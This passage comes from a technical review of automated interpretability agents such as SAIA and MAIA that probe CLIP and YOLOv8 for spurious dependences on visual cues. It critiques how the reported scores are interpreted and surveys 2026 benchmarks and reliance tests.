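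To check these findings outside the generator, Li and colleagues chose real photographs with and without each feature. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and label | Generated, with → without | Real, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 → 0.16 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.03 |
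| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 → 0.33 | 0.49 → 0.07 |

All ten comparisons go in the predicted direction, and the group calls this strong support. For CLIP, they support only the claim that the score is lower. CLIP makes an error only when a wrong label matches the picture better than the right one, and the table includes no wrong labels.

It is also unclear what the right answer would be for a picture of a scientist without the laboratory and the white coat, since a human would hesitate too. Removing these cues does not preserve the label, and the laboratory is a poor example of a misleading feature because it is often the only visible evidence of the job. The wine glass avoids this problem because it is recognizable in any setting, but its score hardly changes in the real photographs.

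The YOLOv8 figures are more worrying. A detector reports an object only if the score exceeds a cut-off. Detection scores can't be negative, so if the average is 0.07, no more than about 30% of the photographs can have scored 0.25 or higher. With a cut-off of 0.25, the detector would therefore have missed at least 70% of the pedestrians in photographs without a crosswalk, and at least 85% of the bikers in unfavourable views. Those are large error slices, if the photographs are typical and really show pedestrians and bikers. (Somebody sitting on a park bench arguably isn't a pedestrian.)

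The scores for pedestrians differ by 0.21 in the generated pictures and by 0.42 in the real ones, but these differences don't establish whether the crosswalk causes the misses. The group chose the photographs only by the feature, so people at a crosswalk may also be larger in the frame, closer to the camera and less hidden by parked cars. The poster's wording, "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", combines a pose with a place. To separate the two, a tester could paint out the stripes under the same pedestrian, run a reconstruction control, and count the detections lost at the cut-off the car would use.

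Li and colleagues say that SAIA is meant to find dependences and leave users to decide whether they are harmful. This is sensible, provided nobody cites a dependence as a proven cause of errors.

### Tests and agents in 2026

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) builds errors into its definition of reliance. For a cue such as the surrounding scene, it compares an edit that makes the cue suggest a wrong answer with a control edit that doesn't mislead:

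$$R = \Pr(\text{wrong after the misleading edit}) - \Pr(\text{wrong after the control edit}).$$

To test the scene, the editor erases an object and leaves the things that usually accompany it. The control uses the same edited picture but asks about an unrelated object that is also absent. Both questions have the same correct answer, and any damage from the editing affects both. On two models, edits that should change nothing moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The calculation uses the model's probability of a wrong answer rather than a count of errors. The same test on YOLOv8 would erase the pedestrian, keep the crosswalk, and check whether the detector still reports a pedestrian.

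Some tasks have no right answer. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) studies vision-language models that choose which product to buy or which résumé to shortlist, and superficial changes of presentation that may steer those choices. In such tasks, a test with generated images can measure how much a model relies on an attribute, but it can't count errors unless someone first decides what the model should choose.

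Researchers still use MAIA itself. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs it with smaller, locally hosted models to label visual concepts, with instructions to conclude after 25 rounds. The instructions also recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment. This keeps each step short, but MAIA may then draw conclusions from small samples, which Rott Shaham and colleagues had warned about.

Other recent evidence on such agents is mixed. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agent configurations 20 tasks that involved investigating features inside a model. The agents came close to an expert baseline at separating a concept from similar ones, but were far behind it at demonstrating a feature's causal effect by using it to change what the model generated.

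*Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that, much like SAIA, forms hypotheses, runs causal experiments and revises its explanations of features. The agent scored 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi, an existing automated method without those steps, and 58% for human experts. The paper takes this as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits the scores, regardless of the method used to explain them. The scoring could also favor a style of description that automated methods share. SAIA's gain over the MAIA-style agent therefore may not carry over to other tasks.

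SAIA measures only the model's inputs and scores, not its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that explanations from such agents can still be valuable if they let people predict the model's behaviour on cases held back from the agent. For SAIA, the cases to hold back are the pictures its generator rarely produces, such as a woman in a suit in an office.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also lists memorisation, in which an agent repeats an earlier analysis from its training data. Li and colleagues have published all their pairs of objects and attributes, so a newer language model's training data may include the fact that one of the tie detectors depends on men. With their method, a tester can easily avoid this by pairing objects and attributes at random for each evaluation and keeping the list private until the agent has finished.
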